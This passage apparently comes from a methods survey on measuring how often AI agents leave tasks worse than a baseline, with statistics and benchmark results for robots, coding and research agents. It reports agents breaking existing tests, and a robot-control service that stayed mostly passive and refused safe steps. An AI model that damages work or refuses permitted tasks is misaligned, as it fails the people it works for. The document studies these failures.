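Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% still scores 0.99. Even the safety score can hide differences in severity. The agents ranked fifth and sixth on Princeton's tracker both comply with the rules on 96% of tasks and have a safety score of 0.98, but the average severity of their violations is 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other.

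The researchers tested 15 models on general research questions and customer-service requests, running each task five times. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Consistency improved much less than accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will still need separate measures of consistency and harm unless they succeed every time. Two agents that both succeed on 60% of tasks can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same 40%, its owner can learn not to give it those tasks, but if it fails at random, the owner has to check everything. The negative-score ratio captures another difference between such agents, which is whether their failures are harmless or do damage.

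### Reporting the size of the losses

Because the ratio ignores the size of each loss, it can fall while the total damage grows. Suppose an agent has five losses of 0.1 in ten tasks, a ratio of 50%. If a developer's change leaves it with a single loss of 1, the ratio drops to 10%. Judged by the ratio alone, this is a large improvement, but the losses now lower the mean by 0.10 instead of 0.05.

Reporting the average loss alongside the ratio would reveal the change. But ten equal losses can have the same average as nine tiny losses and one very large one, so reports should also include the worst cases, for example the average score on the worst 5% of tasks. Kallus relates this kind of figure to the fraction harmed. When outcomes are either good or bad, the average effect and the fraction harmed together determine the average effect on the worst-affected people. This doesn't hold when scores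 vary in size, as they do for most agents, so the worst cases then add information that the average and the ratio don't contain.

### The agent that never acts

An agent that does nothing has a negative-score ratio of 0% against a do-nothing baseline, and no useful agent can beat that. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) encountered a similar problem when it tested a controller, the component that chooses an agent's next action. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the controller chose the worst allowed action 8.7% of the time, compared with 30.9% for random choice. But a fixed rule of always searching, which never commits the agent to anything, chose the worst action only 4.8% of the time. On a separate measure of how useful the actions were, the controller scored slightly higher than the best fixed action.

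Reporting the ratio together with the share of tasks the agent improved solves most of this problem, because the null agent improves nothing. Zhu and colleagues do something similar for robots. They classify each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete (the robot did no harm but didn't finish). Their harm rate and safe success rate are the shares of runs with the first two outcomes.

These outcomes show what a safety measure does besides reducing harm. Zhu and colleagues' proposed system, LEASH, puts three checks around the model that controls the robot. One screens the user's instruction, another reviews each action before the robot carries it out, and a third reviews operations that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. At each check, a fast decision model uses the current camera images to allow or reject the step. The table gives the results without and with LEASH on 92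 simulated tasks, each run three times. The safe incomplete figures are 100% minus the two published rates.

| Model | Harm | Safe success | Safe incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0.0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 9.8% → 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 9.4% → 19.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | 15.6% → 36.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 15.9% → 14.5% |

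LEASH reduced harm and increased safe success for every model, so it did more than make the robots passive. But for GPT-6 Astra, harm fell by 11.2 points while safe success rose by only 1.8. Most of the drop in harm was matched by a rise in unfinished tasks, which the harm rate alone would not show. For GPT-6 Luna, safe success rose by 28 points.

Results on the physical robot were similar, though the test was much smaller. With LEASH, four models each attempted 13 tasks once, did no harm, and succeeded safely on 11. None succeeded at the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing over a small knife. In several of these failed runs, the robot declined the task or kept the knife far from the person.

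The safe success rate also gives some credit for inaction. In 29 of the 92 simulated tasks the instruction is unsafe, and refusing it counts as a safe success. A robot that never moved would therefore have a harm rate of 0% and a safe success rate of about 32%. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, came close, with no harm and 28.2% safe success over 39 runs on a smaller, adapted set of tasks. It had no safe successes on the tasks that required a safer plan, resistance to planted instructions or memory of earlier requests. In one run, after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy, it failed to put down a plate, although doing so was safe. Correct refusals are valuable, but a report should list them separately from completed work.

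### Why a harsher mean is not enough

A mean that severely penalizes bad results can't replace the ratio if scores have a floor of zero. *SQBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can deliver finished work, calculates one of its scores by subtracting a risk penalty from the degree of completion, but it replaces negative results with zero.

The harmonic mean has a different problem. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, ask agents to speed up 498 slow pieces of software and divide each agent's speedup by an expert's. If the expert made a program five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. For $N$ tasks with scores $x_i$, the overall score is

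$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(x_i,\,0.001)}.$$

A task adds 1 to the denominator if the agent matches the expert and 0.5 if it is twice as fast. A score of 0.01 adds 100, and a score at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. Compared with matching the expert, a very good result on a task therefore lowers the denominator by less than 1, while a very bad one can raise it by 999.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each task contributed to this denominator for eight published agents. The worst ten tasks, about 2% of the benchmark, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For the agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a score of 0.00134 made up 33.6%. If the agent had matched the expert on that task, its overall score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

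A difference between two agents on this measure may thus reflect their general skill at optimising software, or it may come from a handful of tasks. To see how much the penalty mattered, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that one task can add at most 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, swapping places with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers argue that the ranking depends on how heavily a benchmark penalises severe slowdowns. They accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalise them, and they don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor.

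A very low score does not necessarily mean that the agent did damage, because a score of 1 means matching the expert's result, not the original program. An agent that submits nothing scores 0.1 if the expert made the program ten times as fast. An agent that halves a program's speed scores 0.25 if the expert doubled it, so it ranks higher even though it did harm. Changes that fail the tests get the same score as an empty submission. To find out how many programs an agent made worse, a reader has to check the individual results and count the programs that fail their tests or run slower than the original.

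## How to estimate the ratio from noisy runs

Noise can push about half of all exact ties below zero, as the timings of unchanged programs in *Accelerate Bench* showed. This happens whenever the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, however small they are. The errors largely cancel in the mean score, but the ratio still counts every tie that falls below zero as a negative score.

The size of the bias depends on how many results lie close to the baseline. If an agent clearly speeds up half of its programs and leaves the rest at their original speed, its measured ratio will be about 25% when it should be zero. A tester can avoid part of this bias by first checking whether the agent's files are identical to the originals. If they are, the score is zero and no timing is needed.

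### Repeats and margins

Averaging $k$ independent measurements reduces the noise, dividing its standard deviation (the typical size of the error) by $\sqrt{k}$. This makes the sign of a real difference easier to see, but an exact tie still comes out negative half the time, however many measurements the tester averages. To handle ties, the tester can set a margin $\delta$ and count a result as negative only if its score is below $-\delta$.

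The table shows how often a result counts as negative when a single score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| True change | One score, no margin | Average of four, no margin | Average of four, margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Gain of 1 point | 31% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Loss of 1 point | 69% | 84% | 16% |
| Loss of 4 points | 98% | over 99.9% | 98% |

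The margin removes nearly all the false losses, but it also hides most real losses of 1 point. If the owner cares about losses that small, the tester needs more measurements and a narrower margin.

To choose the width of the margin, the tester scores the unchanged starting version several times to see how much the baseline varies. A score is the difference between two measurements, so it contains the noise of both. If each measurement has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the score has a standard deviation of about $1.4\sigma$. A margin of $2\sigma$ would then wrongly flag about 8% of ties, and a margin of $2.8\sigma$ about 2%. If the tester measured the baseline only once and that timing was unusually fast, every later result on that task would look like a loss.

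*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) follows this practice for whole benchmarks. It ran each unmodified agent three times, and on one set of 87 tasks the standard deviation of the pass rate was between 3.45 and 4.14 points, depending on the agent. But three runs give only a rough estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

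The noise can also differ greatly between tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and let them find and use published specialist models. It tested 432 configurations, which varied in information, reasoning, instructions to check the answer, time limit and language model, and ran each one five times per task. On the three tasks where the specialist model did better than the language model alone, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations.

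The 54% covers only genuine attempts, which Wiedmann and colleagues define as runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. When they included every run that finished, the share rose to about 61%. The second figure is more relevant to the negative-score ratio, because counting only genuine attempts leaves out the worst results. Both figures depend on the choice of configurations, and the share due to noise would be larger if the configurations were very similar.

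Even after five runs, one configuration's average score on the galaxy task had an uncertainty of ±92% of the gap between the trivial answer's score and the specialist model's. On the two genetics tasks, the uncertainty was only ±13%. A margin wide enough for the galaxy task would hide large losses on the genetics tasks, so each task needs its own margin.

The tester should fix the margins before looking at the agents' scores, because someone who has seen the scores can choose margins that give the ratio they want. Suppose four of an agent's ten scores are −0.06, −0.04, −0.03 and −0.01, and the others are positive. Its ratio is 40% without a margin, 30% with a margin of 0.02, and 10% with a margin of 0.05, which *IDA-Bench* uses.

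### Runs and task averages

Averaging is the right way to handle measurement error, but agents also vary in what they do. Averaging ten timings of one program gives a better estimate of its speed. When an agent attempts the task ten times, however, it writes ten different programs, and a user who runs the agent once gets only one of them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

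A ratio over runs and a ratio over task averages can therefore be very different. Suppose an agent attempts each task four times, scoring +0.5 three times and −0.3 once. Its average is +0.3 on every task, so its ratio over task averages is 0%, but its ratio over runs is 25%. If it instead scores +0.1 three times and −0.9 once, its average is −0.15 on every task. The ratio over runs is still 25%, but the ratio over task averages is 100%.

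The ratio over runs estimates how often someone who uses the agent once will get a bad result. The ratio over task averages shows the share of tasks on which the agent does more harm than good on average, which helps in deciding which tasks to withhold from it. When measurements are noisy and there are several runs, the tester should time each program repeatedly, decide whether it is worse than the baseline, and only then count the runs.

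Rare harm takes many runs to find. If an agent spoils a task in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all be harmless.

Extra tasks usually improve the estimate of the overall ratio more than extra runs on the same tasks. Suppose an agent's true ratio is 20% of runs, and a tester runs it five times on each of 32 tasks. If every run on every task has the same 20% chance of going wrong, the 160 runs give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But if the agent always spoils the same fifth of tasks, the repeats add no information about the ratio on other tasks of this kind, and the standard error is about 7 points. Running the agent once on each of 160 different tasks would give a standard error of about 3 points in both cases.

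*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a small example of this problem. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on average, but it led by 0.300 on one task and would have been slightly behind without it. A follow-up with three runs per configuration combined the three scores for each task before comparing them, which left five pairs rather than fifteen. Treating the runs as fifteen independent pairs would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

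### How precise the ratio is

Even if the tester classifies every result correctly, a small benchmark gives an imprecise ratio. The Wilson interval, which Wiedmann and colleagues use for their failure rates, works well for small counts. If a share $\hat{q}$ of $n$ tasks is negative, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{q} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

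Six negatives in 32 tasks is a ratio of 19%, with an interval from about 9% to 35%. With no negatives in 32 tasks, the interval would still reach 11%. A tester needs about 230 tasks to estimate a ratio near 19% to within 5 points.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent examples of the work the agent will do. It also assumes the count of negatives is correct, so it doesn't account for ties that noise has pushed below zero.

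Comparing two agents on the same tasks calls for a paired test. Suppose the first agent has ten negatives in 50 tasks and the second has four. Eight tasks have left the negative group and two have entered it. The exact McNemar test ignores the 40 tasks on which both agents had the same sign of result, and asks how likely a split at least as uneven as eight to two would be if each of the ten changes could go either way with equal probability. The answer is

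$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 0.11.$$

If eight tasks leave the negative-score group and two enter it, the ratio falls from 20% to 8%, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The test needs the number of tasks that moved in each direction, which can't be worked out from the two totals, ten and four. With the same totals, $p$ would be 0.03 if six tasks had left and none had entered, and 0.18 if all ten had left and four others had entered. With twice as many tasks and the original proportions, sixteen leaving and four entering, $p$ would be about 0.01.

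When there are several runs per task, a tester can use a paired bootstrap instead. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all of both agents' runs on each drawn task, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

Tasks from the same codebase tend to be alike, so they provide less evidence about other codebases than unrelated tasks would. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compares two builds of a coding agent on 128 tasks from 19 codebases. The new build's gain of 4.1 points was 2.9 standard deviations above the run-to-run noise, so the two builds very probably differ on those tasks. But when the researchers resampled whole codebases, the one-sided $p$ was 0.0405, above the limit of 0.025 they had set. They concluded that the test had not yet shown that the gain would carry over to other codebases.

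In the same work, if developers screen five equally good variants against the current version, the highest-scoring one will appear to be ahead by 2.4 points on average. A developer who picks the variant with the fewest negative scores will underestimate its ratio because of the same selection effect, and should measure it again with fresh runs.

### Losses when nothing has changed

Noise causes a further problem when the baseline is the unaided agent, because the baseline then varies from run to run as much as the agent under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten pass rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent and its settings. Results on individual tasks varied much more.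 One agent passed 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five runs, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37% of them.

Some tasks change outcome when the same agent is run again, and the negative-score ratio counts each new failure even if other tasks improve. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these changes for agents that use a classified-ads website. They ran three versions of an agent a second time on the same 224 tasks. The overall success rate moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, but 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed, with 4.9% to 7.6% of the tasks changing in each direction (success to failure and failure to success). A tester who treated the first run as the baseline and the second as a new agent would have measured a negative-score ratio of roughly 5% to 8%, even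 though the agent was the same.

Turning off the model's random choice of words doesn't make whole runs repeatable. Wei and colleagues used a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. The models they ran on their own computers reproduced all 133 steps exactly when given the same input, but whole runs still differed because the website's state and the time of day had changed.

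The right baseline for the number of losses with a new tool is therefore the number between two runs of the unchanged agent. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) makes this comparison for memory systems, which store notes from earlier tasks and give them to the agent later. It tested four memory configurations and an agent without memory, running each four times on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The success rate was 72.95% without memory and between 72.65% and 73.35% with it.

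Xu and colleagues then compared every run that used memory with every run that did not. On average, a run with memory passed 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that the other run failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that the other run passed. When neither run used memory, each passed an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed. Someone with one run of each kind could have reported that memory made the result worse on 3% to 4% of tasks, but rerunning the agent without memory made the result worse on a similar share.

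The researchers also had a language model read the records to see whether the agent had acted on its memories. In 87 runs with memory, the agent failed a task that it had passed in all four runs without memory. The model found that the agent had acted on no memory in 80 of these 87 runs, and it found a harmful use of memory in one. This suggests that memory caused few of the failures, although the researchers had not compared the model's judgments with human ones.

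A tool can still do harm when the numbers of losses are equal. Suppose the unaided agent passes each of two tasks half the time, and a memory raises its success rate to 70% on one and lowers it to 30% on the other. The chance that an unaided run passes and a run with memory fails is 15% on the first task and 35% on the second. The average is 25%, the same as the chance of a loss between two unaided runs. To detect this kind of harm, a tester has to run each task enough times to compare its success rates with and without the memory.

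A single bad result can also disappear when someone repeats the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse*, tested EvoSkill-GUI, a system in which an agent that operates apps on a screen writes and corrects its own instructions. They tried it with two models on 369 desktop tasks, divided into ten groups of applications. Performance fell in two of the 20 combinations of model and group. In one of them, on operating-system tasks, success dropped from the baseline's 70.8% to 66.7%, a difference of one task. Two further runs both reached 79.2%.

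The reruns are good evidence that the drop was noise, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues report no reruns for the other decline, from 60.0% to 46.7% on the email program Thunderbird. Their count of three tasks with negative changes is the net loss in the two groups that declined. It leaves out any tasks that the baseline passed and the agent failed in groups whose totals rose.

A tester who reruns bad results should rerun good ones too. If an agent has no effect and the noise is symmetric, half of its results will be negative. Rerunning only those and keeping the new scores would cut the ratio to 25% without any change in the agent.

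### Which tasks the agent harmed

If an agent passes a task in a single run without a tool and fails it in a single run with the tool, this doesn't show that the tool caused the failure, since the agent might also have failed on another attempt without it. More runs help a tester estimate the success rate in each condition, but they don't show what would have happened in a particular run without the tool.

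Kallus calculated how much such rates can reveal. If the success rate on a task is $a$ without the tool and $b$ with it, then

$$\max(0,\, a-b) \;\le\; \text{share of runs harmed} \;\le\; \min(a,\, 1-b).$$

For example, suppose the success rate is 60% both with and without the tool. The share of runs harmed could be anywhere from zero, if the tool changed no outcomes, to 40%, if it fixed every run that would have failed and caused an equal number of would-be successes to fail. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they would not narrow this range.

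The range can be very wide when a tester has only the totals for a benchmark. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the success rates were 72.95% without memory and 72.65% with the lowest-scoring system. If these rates are exact, the formula puts the share harmed anywhere from 0.3% to about 27%. Knowing the rates for each task usually narrows the range, because the tester can calculate a range for each task and average them.

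Kallus proves that rates of this kind determine the share harmed exactly only if, for each kind of case, the outcome never varies in at least one of the two conditions. A do-nothing baseline often meets this requirement. If the website works and would keep working without the agent, then $a = 1$ and both limits equal $1-b$, the share of runs in which the agent breaks the site. If the site is down and would stay down without the agent, then $a = 0$ and both limits are zero.

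A fixed baseline also makes a single run much more informative. If the original program always takes 100 seconds and the agent's version reliably takes 120, one run is enough to show that the agent made the program slower. We need more runs only to estimate how often the agent does this. We again can't be sure whether a particular run did harm if the baseline is the unaided agent, or if a live system would have changed on its own in unknown ways.

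### What to report

A report of the ratio should state:

- the baseline, and whether it is a fixed result or varies between runs;
- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and whether the ratio is over runs or task averages;
- the margin for a loss, how the tester chose it, and whether this was before seeing the scores;
- how missing, invalid and unfinished results count, and how many results were ties;
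- a 95% interval, and whether groups of tasks come from the same codebase or website;
- for a comparison, how many tasks entered and left the negative group, and how many change between two runs of the unchanged baseline;
- the average loss and the worst losses.

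## How often agents finish below the baseline

Researchers have measured how often agents make things worse when they do research and tune experiments, change existing code, or work on customers' systems. Rates can be compared within a study but usually not across studies, because the studies count different things. One counts results below the version the agent started from, another counts results below a human expert's, and another counts tasks on which the agent broke an existing test.

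### Tuning machine-learning experiments

The most detailed figures come from Huai and colleagues, who publish every agent's score on each of their 30 machine-learning tasks. The agent may change only the training settings available in the original code, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model moves with each correction. It can't change the data or the scoring code. Before each change, it sees the settings, logs and results of every earlier run. Each run uses about a tenth of the normal training to save computing.

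A score of 1 matches the result reported for the original code. The table counts the final scores of six models that companies offer as an online service, each tested once. A result counts as equal to the baseline if its score rounds to 0.000.

| Model | Below the first run | Equal | Above | Negative-score ratio | Average loss | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 17% | 0.24 | 0.305 |
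| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 23 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.407 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 3 | 19 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.175 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.110 |
| GLM-4.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 33% | 0.54 | 0.112 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 2 | 17 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.080 |

GPT-5.5 made the fewest tasks worse, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher mean score and improved three more tasks. GPT-5.5 tied with the first run on five tasks, and Claude on only one. Subtracting GPT-5.5's win rate from 100% would count its ties as losses and give 33%, twice its actual negative-score ratio.

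Thirty tasks are too few to rank these models precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of tasks finished below zero is about 7% to 34% for GPT-5.5 and 22% to 54% for GLM-5.1. Only GLM-5.1 fell below zero on seven tasks, and only GPT-5.5 did on one. If both models were equally likely to fall below zero, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 14, by the exact McNemar test.

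Huai and colleagues also ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, three times on each task. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each had an average score below zero on 9 of the 30 tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B did on 17.

Some of these losses may come from the tasks rather than the agents, because all twelve models followed the same pattern on each of two tasks. On SimpleRL MATH-500, which trains a model to solve math problems, the first run had an accuracy of 15.8%. None of the twelve models averaged more than 6% after any of its five changes, and all twelve scored exactly 5.8% after the first. The same starting settings scored only 5.2% with the full amount of training. On FineWeb Pretraining, all twelve models began far behind the first run and then improved at every step, as they would if each step continued the training from the one before. Without these two tasks, GPT-5.5's ratio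 would be 3 in 28 (11%) and GLM-5.1's would be 9 in 28 (32%).

Other losses are tiny. If a loss had to exceed 0.1 to count, GPT-5.5 and Claude would have two each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro four, GLM-4.7 seven, and Kimi and GLM-5.1 eight each. Nobody knows the right margin for these tasks, because the researchers didn't rerun the unchanged settings to measure how much the results vary.

The same score can reflect very different amounts of damage. On one classification task, three models lowered the accuracy from 70.0% to 66.7% and got −1, the lowest possible score, because the published result, 71.1%, was only slightly above the starting accuracy. On an image task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got −1 after raising the average error from 34.5 to 85.9.

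### Gains that the agent found and then lost

The agent knew the starting settings and their result, so it could have chosen them again for its last run. The six models in the table finished below the first run 49 times, and in 19 of those cases the model had beaten the first run earlier on the same task. Claude did this on four of the six tasks it made worse.

On the image task, GPT-5.5's first change raised the error from 34.5 to 733.7. Its fourth brought the error down to 17.8, about half the starting value. It then made a fifth change and finished at 47.0, which counts as a loss because the error was higher than at the start.

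Smaller models did the same. On a task with a starting accuracy of 83.5%, Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.0% with its first change, kept experimenting, and finished at 81.0%. Gemma2-2B finished ahead of Llama by submitting the starting settings five times, scoring 83.5% each time. A null agent would get the same score without any training runs.

When Huai and colleagues counted the best of the five runs instead of the last, Claude improved 90% of the tasks rather than 77%. Random search, which picks settings blindly, improved 71% rather than 49%, and its mean score rose above those of all the open-weight models. Choosing the best of several noisy results somewhat overstates performance, but the difference is still large.

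People who tune models normally keep the best settings they have found, so the ratio based on the last run overstates the likely damage for them. That ratio is the right figure for an owner who accepts the agent's final change without comparing it with the earlier ones.

More training did not make improvements more common. When three models had the full training budget, all three mean scores rose, but Claude again improved 23 of the 30 tasks and the other two improved slightly fewer than before. The starting settings also do better on many tasks with more training, so the agent has a higher baseline to beat.

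The software around the model also mattered a little. GPT-5.5 improved 20 tasks in the benchmark's own harness, with a mean score of 0.305. In OpenAI's Codex program it improved 21, but its mean score was lower, at 0.266.

### Research and data analysis

Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method rather than adjust settings. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent machine-learning papers and removed the new method each one proposed, but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent then had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to invent a method that beat the older ones.

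An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times and beat the older methods in 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run also beat the method the researchers had removed, which came from a spotlight paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

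The negative-score ratio for these runs is at most 14 in 15. It could be lower because some of the other 14 runs may have matched the baseline or produced no valid result, since the agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The main score doesn't show which runs fell below the baseline. It divides the agent's result by that of the removed method, so 0.9 can be above the older methods on one task and below them on another. When the agent's method does worse than the older ones, the user still has those, so the run has mostly just wasted computing time.

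Agents also often finish below published results. *NatureBench* sets zero at the best result in the source paper, and most scores fall modestly below it. GPT-5.5's median over the tasks with an accepted result was +0.001, and the other 11 agents all had negative medians. A negative median means a negative-score ratio of at least half, but here expert scientists set the baseline.

An early study from 2025, *IDA-Bench*, also uses a human baseline. Its 25 tasks come from data analyses that people published on Kaggle, a data science website. A second language model simulates a user who gives instructions one step at a time, and the agent writes code to clean the data and make predictions, for example of a shop's sales. A score of zero means the agent matched the original human analysis. An agent that did nothing would leave the user with no predictions, so a result slightly below zero could still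 be very useful.

All six models had negative average scores. The published percentages also show how many of the 25 tasks ended in each way.

| Model | No valid predictions | Valid, but short of the human result | At least 0.05 below it | Average score of valid results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 14 | 7 | −0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 12 | 6 | −0.045 |
| o3 | 22 | 2 | 2 | −0.082 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 11 | −0.207 |
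| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 18 | 10 | −0.296 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 14 | 9 | −1.315 |

The third column may include a few exact ties. The fourth shows that when o4-mini and Gemini did worse than the human analyst, they often came close, which a negative average alone doesn't show. A score of −1 means that the agent was as far below the human as the human was below perfection, so DeepSeek-R1's average of −1.315 reflects some very poor predictions.

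OpenAI's o3 has by far the fewest negative results, two in 25 tasks, because it delivered valid predictions on only three. Ranking models by this ratio alone would therefore put o3 first, even though it produced no valid predictions on the other 22 tasks. Its average leaves out those 22 tasks, so it is also hard to compare with the other models' averages.

The results were not very repeatable. DeepSeek-V3 reached the human result on 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 5% in all three attempts. The rates are also a poor guide to what agents do now, because these models are long out of date and the tests cut off each reply at 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) and stopped each piece of code after 200 seconds.

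### Changes to existing code

A program in regular use usually has a suite of tests that its developers run after every change. Each test performs an operation and checks the result. A regression shows up as a test that passed before the change and fails after it. These tests matter because people requesting a change typically describe only the new behaviour they want and don't mention that everything else should keep working.

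*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) used such a suite to test seven coding agents. The tasks are 194 requests for new features and 5 requests to reorganise existing code in Scorch, an open-source library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Scorch has between 160 and 280 existing tests, depending on the version. Many of them generate random inputs and compare Scorch's answers with those of PyTorch, a widely used library. These tests catch damage better than a few fixed examples would.

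The agent has two hours and writes its own tests for the new feature. The researchers then apply its changes to a fresh copy of the program and run both the existing tests and the agent's. A task passes only if every test passes.

| Agent's model | Tasks passed | Tasks on which it broke an existing test | Share of failures that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16% | about 45% |
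| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 19–27% | 44–65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 27–40% | 44–65% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 45% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 35–51% | 44–65% |

Yan and Kjolstad found that between 44.1% and 65.4% of each agent's failures broke at least one existing test. The ranges come from multiplying this share by the agent's failure rate, which gives the share of all tasks on which it broke something.

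The last two columns are easy to confuse because both measure how often a model broke an existing test, one as a share of its failures and the other as a share of all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 broke an existing test on 16% of all tasks, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it fails much less often. The shares of their failures that broke an existing test are similar, at about 45% for Opus 4.7 and 47% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex has the lowest share of failures with a broken test, but it broke existing tests on more tasks than either Claude model.

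An owner who wants to know the risk of handing over a task needs the share of all tasks on which the agent does damage. The share of failures that do damage measures the risk once the agent has already failed. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks in 100 and breaks existing tests on 20 of those 40. A new version fails 15 in 100 and breaks existing tests on 12 of those. The share of failures that do damage has risen from 50% to 80%, but the share of all tasks with damage has fallen from 20% to 12%.

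A rising pass rate doesn't guarantee less damage either. OpenAI's agents passed more tasks with each new model, from 36.2% to 38.7% to 58.8%. From the first model to the second, the change in the share of tasks where the agent broke an existing test was somewhere between a 1-point fall and a 12-point rise. GPT-5.5 did less damage than GPT-5.3-Codex at every value in the possible range.

Like other regression rates, these only approximate a negative-score ratio. An agent that fails only its own new tests has not broken any previously tested behaviour, so its result may be no worse than the original program.

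Taken literally, the rule for passing would also accept an agent that changed nothing, because the existing tests would still pass and there would be no new ones to fail. Yan and Kjolstad therefore check separately for insubstantial changes and for new tests that don't test anything. Their criterion is better suited to finding damage than to measuring how well the new features work.

The damage depends on the agent as well as the task. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed the same tasks barely more often than chance would predict. Each passed dozens of tasks that the other failed, and they had only 31 failures in common across the 199 tasks. An owner therefore can't use one agent's failures to tell which requests are dangerous to give to another.

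All 199 tasks concern one library, and a language model helped write them. The researchers read every task and found them plausible, but the tasks are not a sample of the requests that Scorch's users make. Alonso and colleagues' regression rates come from other codebases and leave out empty patches, so the two sets of figures can't be ranked against each other.

### Work on customers' systems

Yang and colleagues' *FDE-Gym* comes closest to reporting the negative-score ratio directly, because it scores an unchanged customer system as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, scoring below zero on 5% of projects, compared with 60% for Mistral Small 4 and 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That gap is far too large to be noise, but with only 95 projects, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's rate runs from about 2% to 12%.

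Other tests use situations that researchers chose because damage was likely. Mao and colleagues, for example, put a false accusation against working software into every scored run. The resulting rate shows how an agent responds to that situation and can be useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show how often an agent does damage in ordinary work, which also depends on how often the situation comes up. If an agent spoiled 40% of tasks with a false accusation, and one request in 50 contained one, these cases would add less than 1 percentage point to its negative-score ratio.

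### Why agents finish below the baseline

Most of the explanations come from researchers who read the agents' logs and looked for the step where things went wrong. Reading logs can show how a particular run failed, but is weaker evidence about what causes failures in general.

Huai and colleagues tested whether a lack of feedback causes agents to finish below the baseline. They gave Qwen3-32B the result of the first run but hid the results of its own changes. The share of tasks it improved fell from 60% to 50%, and its mean score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. Some losses therefore happen because an agent doesn't know what its earlier changes did. But this can't be the main cause in the ordinary tests, where the agent saw all the results and still finished below the first run on many tasks.

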